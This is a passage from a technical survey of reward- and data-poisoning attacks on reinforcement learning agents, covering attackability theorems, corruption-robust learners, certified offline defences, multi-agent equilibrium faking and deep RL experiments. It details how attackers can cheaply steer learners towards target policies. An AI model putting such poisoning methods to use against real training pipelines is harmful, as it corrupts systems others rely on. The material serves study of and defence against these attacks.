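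The proof for negative ε* follows the same logic as the drug example. Suppose an attack succeeded with little tampering. The learner would then follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, so its estimates would become accurate for every action whose features are combinations of those it keeps seeing. Since the learner still prefers the target policy, its estimated weights would meet the conditions with a margin of at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that ε*, the largest possible margin, is negative.

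### Earlier results as special cases

When each episode has one step, the program reduces to the condition that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for linear bandits, where an arm's reward is linear in its features.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also apply it to Rangi and colleagues' two-room example and report ε* = −0.1, the difference between 0.5 for obeying and 0.6 for the detour. That value is correct if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the robot sometimes starts at the dock. But the third condition, as written, allows rewards outside that range. A table with four entries has d = 4, so the length limit is 2, which allows a reward of −1 for moving from the hall. With that reward, the attack would succeed.

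For tables with a cap Δ on each change to a reward, they replace the length limit with that cap and obtain

ε* = (2/(1 + γ)) × (Δ − Δ₃),

where Δ₃ is the threshold above which Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved that their non-adaptive attack on Q-learning succeeds. In the five-state chain, Δ₃ is 0.132, so a cap of 0.2 gives a margin of about 0.072. This is the margin of one particular attack, however, and a better attack could have a larger one. If the formula gave the true maximum, every attack with a cap below 0.132 would fail, yet some succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The derivation in the appendix doesn't lead to the formula either, since its last step replaces 1 − γ with 1 + γ. The formula therefore supports the claim that attacks above the threshold succeed, but doesn't establish a boundary.

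### How much protection the theorem gives

An environment counts as robust if at least one no-regret learner resists every attack that requires little manipulation, because "attackable" means that every no-regret learner is vulnerable to some such attack. A negative ε* therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm in use is safe.

The learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear Q-values to past experience and adds an exploration bonus. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe it as the vanilla version, but their proof changes the penalty that pulls its weights towards zero. The original penalty is 1, while in the proof it is 4HS√(dt) in episode t, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and d the number of features. For an environment with 20 states, ten features and ten steps, the size they use in one test, the penalty reaches about 358,000 after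 20,000 episodes. Each episode adds at most 1 to the weight of the data, so the penalty still outweighs the data by about 18 to 1. The data can't outweigh the penalty until after 6.4 million episodes. The modified learner is still no-regret, with regret of order T^(3/4), but the theorem describes what happens in extremely long training runs.

Success also requires the target action to be strictly best at every step and in every state the target policy visits. The theorem doesn't rule out attacks that produce a nearly identical policy, or a merely bad one, which may be enough for an attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to an attacker who accepts any of several actions in each state, as long as all the acceptable policies visit the same states.

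### Attacking without the model

The program requires the attacker to know the features, rewards and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues design a two-stage attack for an attacker who knows only the features. In the first stage, the attacker steers the learner towards the target policy with invented rewards, even for target actions, while estimating how each action affects the next state. Once the target policy looks best according to the estimates, the attacker keeps the false rewards fixed and collects episodes in which the learner follows that policy, to find out what it really earns.

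In the second stage, the attacker goes back to giving nearly true rewards for target actions and penalises other actions just enough to keep them unattractive to the learner, with a margin for error. Small corrections to the rewards for target actions offset the distortion that the first stage left in the learner's data.

If the first stage lasts T₁ episodes, the total cost is at most of the order of

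HT₁ + d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S (√(T·T₁) + T/√T₁),

ignoring logarithms. A longer first stage gives better estimates but leaves more false data behind. With T₁ = √T, both terms in the bracket equal T^(3/4), and so the total cost grows like T^(3/4).

This bound assumes that both stages find a sufficient margin, that the learner is of a particular model-building type, and that its regret stays low despite the false data from the first stage. The paper does not prove this last condition. The constants are also very large. In the environment with 20 states, it takes about 10¹⁷ episodes for the bound, ignoring constant factors, to fall below the most an attacker could change. If either stage fails, the algorithm reports "non-attackable", which means only that this particular attack has no guarantee.

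### Tests on Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL to train a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three standard simulations, in which the agent must make a two-legged robot run forwards (Half-Cheetah), drive a car up a hill (MountainCar), and balance a rod upright (Pendulum).

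CTRL involves randomness, so repeated runs on the same task produce different features. The program classified some of the results as attackable and others as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 of each, attacked a learner in every one for up to 20,000 episodes, and compared the outcomes with the predictions. They judged success by whether the attacker's cumulative changes levelled off and whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted.

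| Task | Attacker's goal | Predicted attackable: cost levelled off / goal reached | Predicted robust: cost did not level off / goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the rod at 90° | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The predictions were right far more often than chance. But in 7% to 12% of the environments classed as robust, the learner still learned the behaviour the attacker wanted. The behavioural test is looser than the theorem's definition, which may explain some of these cases. For instance, a cheetah passed if its average speed was negative. The cost test is also approximate, since it checks whether later costs fall below a straight line fitted to the first 500 points of the cost curve.

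The program classified a set of learned features, not a task. Half-Cheetah appears in both columns, so the experiment can't show whether Half-Cheetah itself is robust or vulnerable. The paper is inconsistent about whether the result holds for the original environment. Its main text says it may not, but its conclusion says the test accurately predicts success there.

The attacks may also have failed because the features classed as robust were worse, making it hard for a learner to learn any policy from them, including the correct one. The researchers stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand to obtain enough environments of both kinds, which could have affected the quality of the features. Scores for unattacked learners in both groups would help to settle this.

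The paper's graphs of learners converging on the target policy are weaker evidence than the percentages in the table because the graphs, unlike the percentages, rely on the distance between the weights of two neural networks. A distance near zero means that the networks behave alike, but networks that are far apart can too, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but none of its outputs.

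In a separate test on artificial environments, the researchers checked how errors in the model affect the classification. When they added noise to the rewards, clear cases almost always kept their label, while agreement for cases near the boundary fell from 98% to 60%. Noise in the transitions never changed the label, but noise in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, often changed it even at low levels.

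### Learners that allow for a budget

The attacks above exploit learners that treat every reward as genuine. Other learners, such as Liu and Lai's variant of UCB, remain close to optimal as long as the total tampering stays below some amount C. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker's goal or method, but it depends on C.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) traces how these guarantees improved. In 2018, Lykouris and colleagues proved a regret bound in which C multiplied a term that depends on T. Later bounds add the two instead, so if the term is 1,000 and C is 100, the bound falls from 100,000 to 1,100. For linear bandits with d features, researchers reached the best possible rate, d√T + dC, in 2022. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports a similar result for MDPs. Regret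 over K episodes is of order √K plus the total corruption of the losses and transitions, and no learner can improve on this.

These guarantees are consistent with the theorems about attacks that need little corruption, because the two usually measure corruption differently. When an attacker maintains a false environment, an altered entry counts in the attack theorems only when the learner encounters it. In many robustness theorems, it counts in every episode, even if the learner never encounters it. By that measure, the total corruption C grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the guarantee becomes useless.

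Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, count only the changes to rewards that the learner observes. Their attacker sees each action before deciding whether to falsify its reward, and the true rewards may also vary arbitrarily from round to round. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action, to make up for the rounds in which they chose something else. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for rare actions. If the learner chooses an action with probability 1%, changing its reward by 1 changes the result of the division by 100.

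The best earlier regret bound against this attacker was of order d^(3/2)√T + dC. Di and Gu's algorithm reduces it to d√T + dC. This lowers the term that does not depend on the attacker to the best known rate without corruption, and leaves the dC term, which is unavoidable, unchanged. The learner also has to know C in advance.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound that looks stronger but applies to learners with full information, which also see the losses of actions they didn't take. Its main part is U + √(UC), where U depends on the environment and grows only like log²T. With U = 100 and C = 10,000, this is 1,100. Researchers who prove bounds of this form also tend to measure regret by the losses the learner receives, including false ones, so low regret doesn't necessarily mean that the learner did well on the true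 task.

Protecting a learner against an attack budget can reduce its reward even when nobody attacks. In the news site example, article A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.9. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 each time the site shows A makes A appear to earn 0.8, and a budget of 1,000 lets the attacker do this 5,000 times. Suppose instead that A does earn 0.8 and there is no attacker. A site protected against a budget of 1,000 can't rule out the attack until it has shown A 5,000 times, which loses 500 in reward compared with showing B. By the same reasoning, any learner that withstands changes totalling C must lose reward on the order of C in some environments without an attacker.

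### Certificates for offline learners

A certificate gives the owner of a particular system a number to check. It guarantees that no change to r or fewer parts of a dataset could have altered a given decision or lowered the expected score below a given level. Regret bounds don't provide such a number because they compare a learner with an optimal policy that nobody knows.

*COPA* (2022) introduced the first certificates of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. The defender divides the recorded trajectories (one per episode) into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. An attacker who alters one trajectory can change only one vote. If 36 of 50 policies vote to brake and 14 vote to accelerate, ten altered trajectories could narrow the vote to 26 against 24, but braking would still win.

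COPA certifies a total score by searching every course an episode could take after an attack. This works only if the list of actions is finite and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The search also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In the Atari game Freeway, it could cover only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by using differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. The defender adds random noise during training, so that no small set of records can have much influence on the result. If the unpoisoned policy has an expected score of J and scores lie between 0 and b, then a policy trained on poisoned data scores at least

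e^(−κ) × (J − bδ).

κ and δ describe how much a set of r changes can affect the outcome of training. Both shrink with more noise and grow with r. If J is 16, b is 30, κ is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the guaranteed score is 9.7. The method also works with continuous actions and random environments.

Both defences reduce performance on clean data. The table gives results for deep Q-networks, with the average number of altered trajectories that a decision could withstand:

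| Training | Freeway score | Trajectories withstood | Breakout score | Trajectories withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At medium noise, Liu and colleagues' method lowers the score by about 17% in either game, close to the drop with COPA. At that noise level, it offers much more protection than COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. Some learning algorithms perform poorly with the noise. In Breakout, the score of another algorithm, C51, fell from 389.3 to 102.7 at the highest setting.

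Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway an attacker could poison 7.17% of the trajectories without halving the expected score, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The first figure is 70 of the 976 trajectories in their dataset. The second would be less than a tenth of one trajectory, so it makes no sense as a share of the same dataset, and the ratio of the two exaggerates the improvement. COPA's certificate also covers one shortened episode, whereas Liu and colleagues' certificate covers the average over all episodes.

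The 7.17% figure is also for an attacker who alters whole trajectories. When the attacker could edit individual rows instead, the average decision in Freeway was safe from at most 160 changes in a dataset of two million rows.

### Betting on a frugal attacker

Banihashem and colleagues' defence assumes no limit on how much the attacker changes, but it covers only attacks that change as little as the attacker's goal requires. A certificate would also hold against an attacker who changed more than necessary, as long as the number of altered trajectories stayed within the certificate's limit.

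Banihashem and colleagues derive versions of the defence for a known and an unknown attack margin ε. In both cases they also bound how much worse the defended policy can be than the attacker's target policy. If the margin is unknown and there is no attack, the learner may mistake a naturally narrow gap between the best and second-best policies for a sign of tampering, and give up some reward to defend against it.

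## Proofs about poisoning several learners at once

When several learners share an environment, each one's actions affect what the others earn. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each must pass on its left or its right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side, and 0 if they choose different sides and collide. Each robot's best choice depends on the other's, so an attacker can't simply make a target policy "the best one", as it could with a single learner.

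The standard model of such a task is the Markov game. In each state, every learner chooses an action, and the joint action (all their choices together) determines each learner's reward and the probability of each next state. In a two-player zero-sum game, one learner gains exactly what the other loses. A general-sum game has no such restriction.

In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain by changing only its own policy. The corridor has three: both robots go left, both go right, or each picks a side at random. An attacker who only makes the target policy an equilibrium can't be sure that the learners will settle on it. An action is strictly dominant if it is better for a learner than any other action, whatever the other learners do. If every learner has a strictly dominant action, the combination of those actions is the only Nash equilibrium, and the learners can find it without predicting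 what the others will do.

### Attacking two learners together

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) uses a small game to argue against attacking each learner separately. The first number in each cell is learner 1's reward and the second is learner 2's.

| | Learner 2: action 1 | Learner 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
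| Learner 1: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to choose action 1. For learner 1, action 1 earns 3 instead of 2 if learner 2 chooses action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if learner 2 chooses action 2. The same holds for learner 2. Action 1 is already dominant for both by a margin of 1, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

An attacker who treats each learner as if alone sees only that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0. Suppose the dataset has 10 rows for each joint action in which the learners choose the same action, and 90 for each in which they choose different ones. Action 1 then averages (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2 and action 2 averages (90 × 2 + 10 × 0)/100 = 1.8. Just to make these averages equal, the attacker must change each learner's rewards by a total of 60.

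In this game, separate attacks change rewards needlessly only when the data are unbalanced, although Wu and colleagues conclude that they always do. If all four joint actions appear equally often, the averages are 2 and 1, and the separate attacks change no rewards either. Avoiding the needless changes also requires learners that can see each other's actions, as theirs can. A learner that recorded only its own actions would calculate the same 1.2 and 1.8 and choose action 2.

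Suppose the attacker wants both learners to choose action 2, with a margin of 0.1. Raising both rewards in the bottom right cell from 0 to 1.1 makes that pair of actions an equilibrium, for a total change in rewards of 2.2. But the top left cell is still an equilibrium and gives each learner 3, so the learners may well stay there. To make action 2 dominant, the attacker must also make it the better reply to action 1, for instance by lowering both rewards in the top left cell from 3 to 1.9. This brings the total change to 4.4.

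### Poisoning a shared dataset

Wu and colleagues find the cheapest way to make a target policy dominant when n learners train on the same dataset. For a game with one state and one step, the attacker minimises the total change to the recorded rewards, subject to three conditions:

- Rᵢ(a) is learner i's average poisoned reward over the rows with joint action a.
- Rᵢ(target action, others' actions) ≥ Rᵢ(any other action, others' actions) + ι, for every learner and every combination of the others' actions.
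- Every poisoned reward lies between −b and b.

This is a linear program. The second condition makes it large, since n learners with A actions each require n(A − 1)A^(n−1) comparisons. With two actions each, two learners require 4 comparisons and ten learners require 5,120. In a longer game, Q-values replace the rewards. The attacker calculates them backwards from the last step, assuming that everyone follows the target policy afterwards.

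Many offline algorithms allow for the errors in a finite dataset. The game they solve may have any rewards and transitions within some margin of the estimates, so the attacker requires the lowest plausible Q-value of the target action to exceed the highest plausible Q-value of every other action by ι. The attacker's problem is still a linear program. The attacker doesn't have to know which algorithm the learners use. It only has to know margins wide enough to include the game they solve, and to know that the learners never choose a dominated action.

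Wu and colleagues prove that the attack can't be guaranteed to work on some learners unless every joint action appears in the data in every state at every step. The program has a solution if ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ, where H is the number of steps and ρ is the margin of error on each reward. For two learners with two actions, ten states, ten steps, b = 1, ι = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 1,200 rows for each joint action in each state at each step, or about 480,000 rows in total.

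The attack's cost depends on the dominance gaps, which measure how far the target action falls short of the margin it needs, for each learner and each combination of the others' actions. In a one-step game, the cost is at least the sum of the gaps times the number of rows for the rarest joint action, and at most that sum times the number of rows for the most common one. In the example with action 2 as the target, there are four gaps of 1.1, so with 50 rows for every joint action the cost is 220.

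In the worst case the cost grows exponentially with the number of learners. Wu and colleagues construct datasets for which it is at least

N · H · |S| · n · A^(n−1) · (2b + 2ρ + ι),

where N is the smallest number of rows for any joint action and |S| is the number of states. With one state, one step, two actions, one row per joint action, b = 1 and negligible ρ and ι, this is 8 for two learners and 10,240 for ten. But the dataset grows just as fast, from 8 recorded rewards to 10,240, and the average change per reward is 1 in both cases. The exponential cost is therefore mostly a result of requiring every joint action to be on record.

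### Faking an equilibrium in a zero-sum game

To make an action dominant, an attacker must make it the best choice against every joint action of the other learners, including those they will stop playing once they follow the target policy. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) only requires the target policy to be the unique Nash equilibrium in every state and at every step. Its method covers two-player zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, and the target policy must choose a single action in each state.

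Because learner 2 receives the negative of learner 1's reward, one table of Q-values describes both. Writing π₁ and π₂ for the target actions, the condition is

Q(a₁, π₂) < Q(π₁, π₂) < Q(π₁, a₂)

for every other action a₁ of learner 1 and a₂ of learner 2. Each learner then loses by straying alone. (The paper prints these inequalities the other way round, but its examples follow this version.) Such an equilibrium is automatically the only one. If a zero-sum game had a second equilibrium, the learners could combine one half of each and obtain a third with the same value. The strict inequalities rule that out.

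The attacker must also allow for the set of games that the learners may infer from the poisoned data. For a learner that takes averages, the set contains one game. For one that considers an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate, it contains two, and for others it may be a region of games. The attack is certain to work if every game in the set has the target as its unique equilibrium.

Checking this exactly is usually intractable. Wu and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a box, which gives each Q-value its own range, and require the inequalities to hold throughout the box by a margin of at least ι. For attacks on rewards, this produces a linear program. The box and the margin both make the conditions stricter, although Wu and colleagues call the program a relaxation. Any solution is therefore a successful attack, though possibly not the one that changes the data least.

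A solution exists if ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(4H). The proof uses a simple attack that reports 0 when both learners obey, b when only learner 1 obeys and −b when only learner 2 does. The condition is stricter than this attack needs. For a single step with b = 1 and ι = 0.1, it requires ρ to be at most 0.225, but the attack works up to 0.45. The dataset also needs fewer joint actions than the dominance attack does. It needs only those in which at least one learner obeys, which is five out of nine when each learner has three actions.

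Wu and colleagues tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, with those five outcomes on record and "both play rock" as the target. The attack changes the result of rock against paper from −1 to 0.01 for the player who chose rock, and makes the mirror-image change for the other player, so paper appears to lose slightly to rock. These changes total 2.02, compared with 4 for the simple attack. If all nine outcomes were on record, making rock dominant would take changes totaling 4.02, so requiring only an equilibrium roughly halves the total here.

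A second test doesn't establish a similar advantage for the equilibrium attack, although its figures suggest one. In matching pennies, with 100 samples of each outcome and "both play heads" as the target, the reward changes totaled 99.47 on average for the equilibrium attack and 198.38 for the dominance attack. The difference appears to come from how the changes are counted. The dominance attack counts changes to both learners' rewards, while the equilibrium attack counts each zero-sum change once. Judging by the average rewards, the single change that makes heads the equilibrium also makes it dominant for both players.

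An attacker can't use poisoned data to install an equilibrium in which the learners randomise, because the exact probabilities shift with the slightest change in rewards. Learners with any uncertainty about the rewards would therefore disagree about the probabilities. Someone who can change the game's own rewards doesn't have this problem. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to install such an equilibrium in zero-sum games and identifies which randomised policies can become the unique equilibrium.

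The attack on rock-paper-scissors also relies on a reward of 0.01, which would look strange in a game where players can only win, lose or draw. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a designer who knows the game and may use only rewards from a fixed list. To create a strict equilibrium in a zero-sum game, the list must contain at least three values, because the chain of inequalities has three levels. An attacker could therefore fake a strict equilibrium in a game with draws, but not in one where every play ends in a win or a loss. In a general-sum game, two values are enough to create dominant actions. With only −1, 0 and 1 available, the cost in rock-paper-scissors rises from 2.02 to 4.

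Outside zero-sum games, a strict equilibrium need not be unique, as the example with action 2 showed. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the designer publicly recommend the desired behaviour. A learner who expects the others to follow the recommendation then has only one rational choice, but a hidden attacker can't make a public recommendation.

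### Learners that train while they play

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers a one-state game in which each player runs a no-regret algorithm and sees only its own losses. A player's regret is how much more it lost than it would have by always playing the single best action, had the others made the same moves. A designer who knows the game may change every loss, within limits.

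Their method does not change the losses for the target joint action, and it makes each player's part of that action dominant. With two players, one who deviates alone loses ρ/2 more than when both follow the target, and one who follows it alone loses ρ/2 less. Deviating therefore always adds ρ/2 to a player's loss. If each player's regret is 1,000 and ρ is 0.5, each deviates at most 4,000 times on average, so at most 8,000 rounds depart from the target joint action, however long training lasts. For M players whose regret over T rounds is of order T^α, the number of such rounds is of order MT^α, and the total change to the losses also grows like T^α.

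If a target loss is already at the limit, Ma and colleagues also distort that loss by a shrinking amount, as Ma and Zhou do for a single learner. The total distortion they apply still grows more slowly than T.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends the problem to Markov games with any number of learners. The attacker can replace actions, falsify rewards, or do both. Average rewards, both true and falsified, must lie between 0 and 1. As with a single learner, an attack that changes only actions or only rewards can fail.

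In their counterexample for swapped actions, two learners always receive the same reward: 1 each if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect, which is the worst joint action, so swaps fail for the same reason as when the target is a bandit's worst arm.

The counterexample for false rewards has two steps. If both learners defect at the first step, they each receive 0.2 and have a 90% chance of reaching a bad state, where defecting earns 0.1. Otherwise they reach a good state, where defecting earns 0.9. If either learner cooperates at the first step, the good state has the 90% chance instead. Always defecting earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38 on average. A learner that cooperates once and then defects averages at least 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, even if the attacker reports 0 for the first step. As in Rangi and colleagues' two-room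 example, the attacker could prevent this only by regularly falsifying rewards for target actions. Both counterexamples apply only to attacks that depend on the current step, state and joint action. They don't rule out that an adaptive attack could do better.

Liu and Lai also describe games where the attacker needs only one kind of tampering. Swapping actions is enough if, in every state at every step, some joint action is worse than the target joint action for all learners. When any learner deviates from its target action, the attacker executes either the target joint action or the worse one, and the chance of executing the target rises with the number of learners that chose their target actions. With two learners, that chance is 50% if neither did and 75% if one did, so each learner can improve its own prospects by choosing its target action. Falsifying rewards is enough if the rewards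 for the target actions are so high that the attacker can lower the reward for deviating by more than a learner could recover later.

The mixed attack avoids these restrictions. It applies Rangi and colleagues' combined attack to each learner: whenever a learner chooses an action other than its target, the attack substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The environment therefore always receives the target joint action, so no learner's choice affects the others' rewards or the next state.

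If each of m learners has a regret of at most ℛ, together they depart from the target policy at most mℛ/R_min times in expectation. R_min is the smallest average reward that any learner receives under that policy. The expected total of swaps and changes to rewards is at most 2mℛ/R_min. With three learners, a regret of 1,000 and an R_min of 0.2, the two bounds are 15,000 and 30,000. As with a single learner, the attacker doesn't need to know the environment, but R_min must be positive.

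An attacker may also know what it wants without knowing which policy would achieve it. Liu and Lai give this attacker its own reward signal to maximise. The attacker first controls every learner's actions for a number of episodes, reporting a reward of 1 to every learner while it estimates which joint policy serves it best. It then applies the mixed attack with that policy as the target. Liu and Lai prove a guarantee for learners that use V-learning, an algorithm in which each learner updates independently. If the first phase lasts K^(2/3) of the K episodes, both the amount of tampering and the attacker's loss of reward relative to the best joint policy grow like K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

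In simulations, three can-collecting robots trained for ten million episodes while an attacker tried either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two's. Not knowing the best target policy made little difference to the results. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker, since for robots like these, with τ = K^(2/3) and 95% confidence for each error estimate, the bound on the attacker's shortfall per episode is about 48, although an episode can't yield more than 6.

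A further simulation used the two-step counterexample. When the target was for both learners always to defect, the costs of swapping alone and of false rewards alone grew in proportion to training time, while the cost of the mixed attack grew more slowly. When the target was to defect only in the good state, all three attacks succeeded, and their costs grew more slowly than training time.

### Misleading a player about its opponent

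A player can also mislead another without touching its rewards. In McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, the attacker is one of two players in a Markov game. The victim knows its own rewards but has only a false account of the attacker's. The victim is the row player in their example, and its reward comes first:

| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim: up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
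| Victim: down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows the attacker's true rewards, it expects the attacker to play "left", so it plays "down" and earns 1, while the attacker earns 0. (The paper calls this the only equilibrium, but there are others in which the attacker sometimes plays "right" and still earns 0.) If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker prefers "right", the victim plays "up". The attacker then plays "left" and earns 5, while the victim earns 0.

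In general, the victim has a set of policies that it thinks the attacker might follow, and chooses its own policy to do best in the worst case over that set. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the set consists of mixtures of a limited number of policies, the attacker can calculate its best response in polynomial time, using linear programs and working backwards from the last step. The attacker considers claiming only false rewards that would make one of its policies dominant, so that a rational victim must expect exactly that policy. It can find the best such claim efficiently, but a different kind of claim might work better.

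A victim can protect itself by ignoring the claim and preparing for any opponent. In the example, it would choose "up" or "down" with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5. That is half what it would earn by believing a true claim, and the attacker can still earn 2.5 by playing "left". The theory also assumes the victim settles on its policy before play. If the game were repeated, a victim that learned from its own rewards could discover that "up" earned it nothing.

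### What each attack assumes

| Attack | Games | What the learners are assumed to do | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dominant policy | General-sum, any number of learners | Never choose a dominated action | The dataset and the learners' margins of error |
| Wu and colleagues, unique equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum | Compute a Nash equilibrium of a plausible game | The dataset and the learners' margins of error |
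| Ma and colleagues, false losses | One state, any number of players | Have low regret | The whole game and the regret rate |
| Liu and Lai, mixed attack | General-sum, any number of learners | Have low regret | A target policy with positive rewards for everyone |
| Liu and Lai, exploring first | General-sum, any number of learners | Run V-learning | Its own reward after each step |
| McMahan and colleagues, false claims | Two players | Do best in the worst case they consider possible | Both players' rewards, the transitions and how the victim reasons |

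The mixed attack requires the least knowledge but the most access, since the attacker must intercept every learner's actions and rewards as they happen. The offline attackers can finish before training starts, but they must assume more about how the learners will use the data.

All these attacks except the false claims also require the attacker to be able to alter every learner's feedback, and access to only some learners' feedback may not be enough. In the first two-learner game, an attacker who could alter only learner 1's rewards could make action 2 dominant for learner 1, but learner 2 would keep choosing action 1.

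## Simulations that degrade or redirect deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values or chooses the actions directly. An attacker can then no longer calculate the smallest change that works. Ma and colleagues' calculation requires a condition for every action in every state, and there can be too many states to list. A network that learns Pong from four images of 80 × 80 pixels receives 25,600 numbers at each step, and the joint angles of a simulated robot vary continuously. A false reward in one state also shifts the network's estimates in other states, by amounts that depend on the whole course of training.

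Researchers therefore design an attack that seems likely to work, run it, and compare the learner's score with that of an untampered copy.

### Altered frames in Pong

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) reports an early experimental attack on a deep Q-network (DQN) as it learned to play Pong. The attacker alters the pixels of each frame before the network receives it, but can't alter the score. Each change is limited in size, but the attacker can alter any number of frames.

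The attacker knows the image format, the reward function and roughly how often the DQN refreshes its target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the values of next states during updates. Because the attacker doesn't know the network's weights, it trains a replica on the same game alongside the victim. It uses the replica to find a small change to each frame that would make the action chosen by the attacker's target policy look best. Images that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task, so the changes should also work on the victim.

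Untampered training took about 16 hours to reach an average of 51% wins against a simple opponent. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the average reward under attack diverged from that of the untampered run after 12 epochs, but this doesn't show how large the difference was. Because the attack continues throughout training, a low reward could also mean that the altered frames were misleading the network at that moment, rather than that it had learned a bad policy.

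The altered frames also affect the learned policy only indirectly. The DQN's update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whichever action it belongs to, so making an action look best in that state doesn't directly teach the learner to take it. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang object that the attack treats actions like labels in supervised learning and ignores their effect on later states.

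### Choosing which updates to poison

Sun and colleagues attack policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Such a learner typically collects a batch of experience with its current policy, uses the batch to update that policy and then discards it. The attacker intercepts the batch before the update and can change its states, actions or rewards. The attacker can poison only a limited number of updates and can change each batch only by a limited amount.

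The attacker knows the learner's update rule but doesn't know the environment and can't practise in it. It can therefore predict how the learner would respond to a poisoned batch, using either the learner's real policy or an imitation. The attacker estimates how much a change of the permitted size would harm the policy, and saves its limited number of attacks for the updates where the learner is most sensitive.

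Lowering the learner's reward is harder than teaching it a known target policy, because the attacker must first find out which behaviour is bad. An action with a low immediate reward may lead to a much better state, so luring the learner towards it could help the learner.

Sun and colleagues report success at both goals with several learners and environments. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) later tested the version that imitates the policy against PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, learning to control a simulated swimming robot. The average reward over 600 episodes fell 15%, from 30.07 to 25.49. The attacker was apparently free to alter every batch, so this test doesn't measure the benefit of choosing which updates to attack.

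### Penalties for arbitrary actions

Xu, Zeng and Singh also designed attacks that require much less knowledge. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the learner's algorithm or how the environment works. The attacks are open-loop and use a false reward function that never changes.

Both attacks start from a random policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to every state. The action evasion attack subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the learner takes the assigned action. In a maze, the penalised direction is probably the correct one at some junction, so the learner never gets out. If the maze has no walls, the learner can avoid the penalised moves by taking another route, and the action inducing attack may do more harm. This attack penalises every action except the assigned one, so the learner ends up following the random policy. For continuous actions,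 the penalty depends on whether the learner's action is within a set distance of the assigned one.

Xu and colleagues tested two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks. They also tested four algorithms for continuous actions (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on four simulated robots. Their baseline attack adds or subtracts the same amount at random times. The table gives scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot that trained for 600,000 steps. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

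| Share of rewards changed | TD3: random times | TD3: evasion | TD3: inducing | SAC: random times | SAC: evasion | SAC: inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

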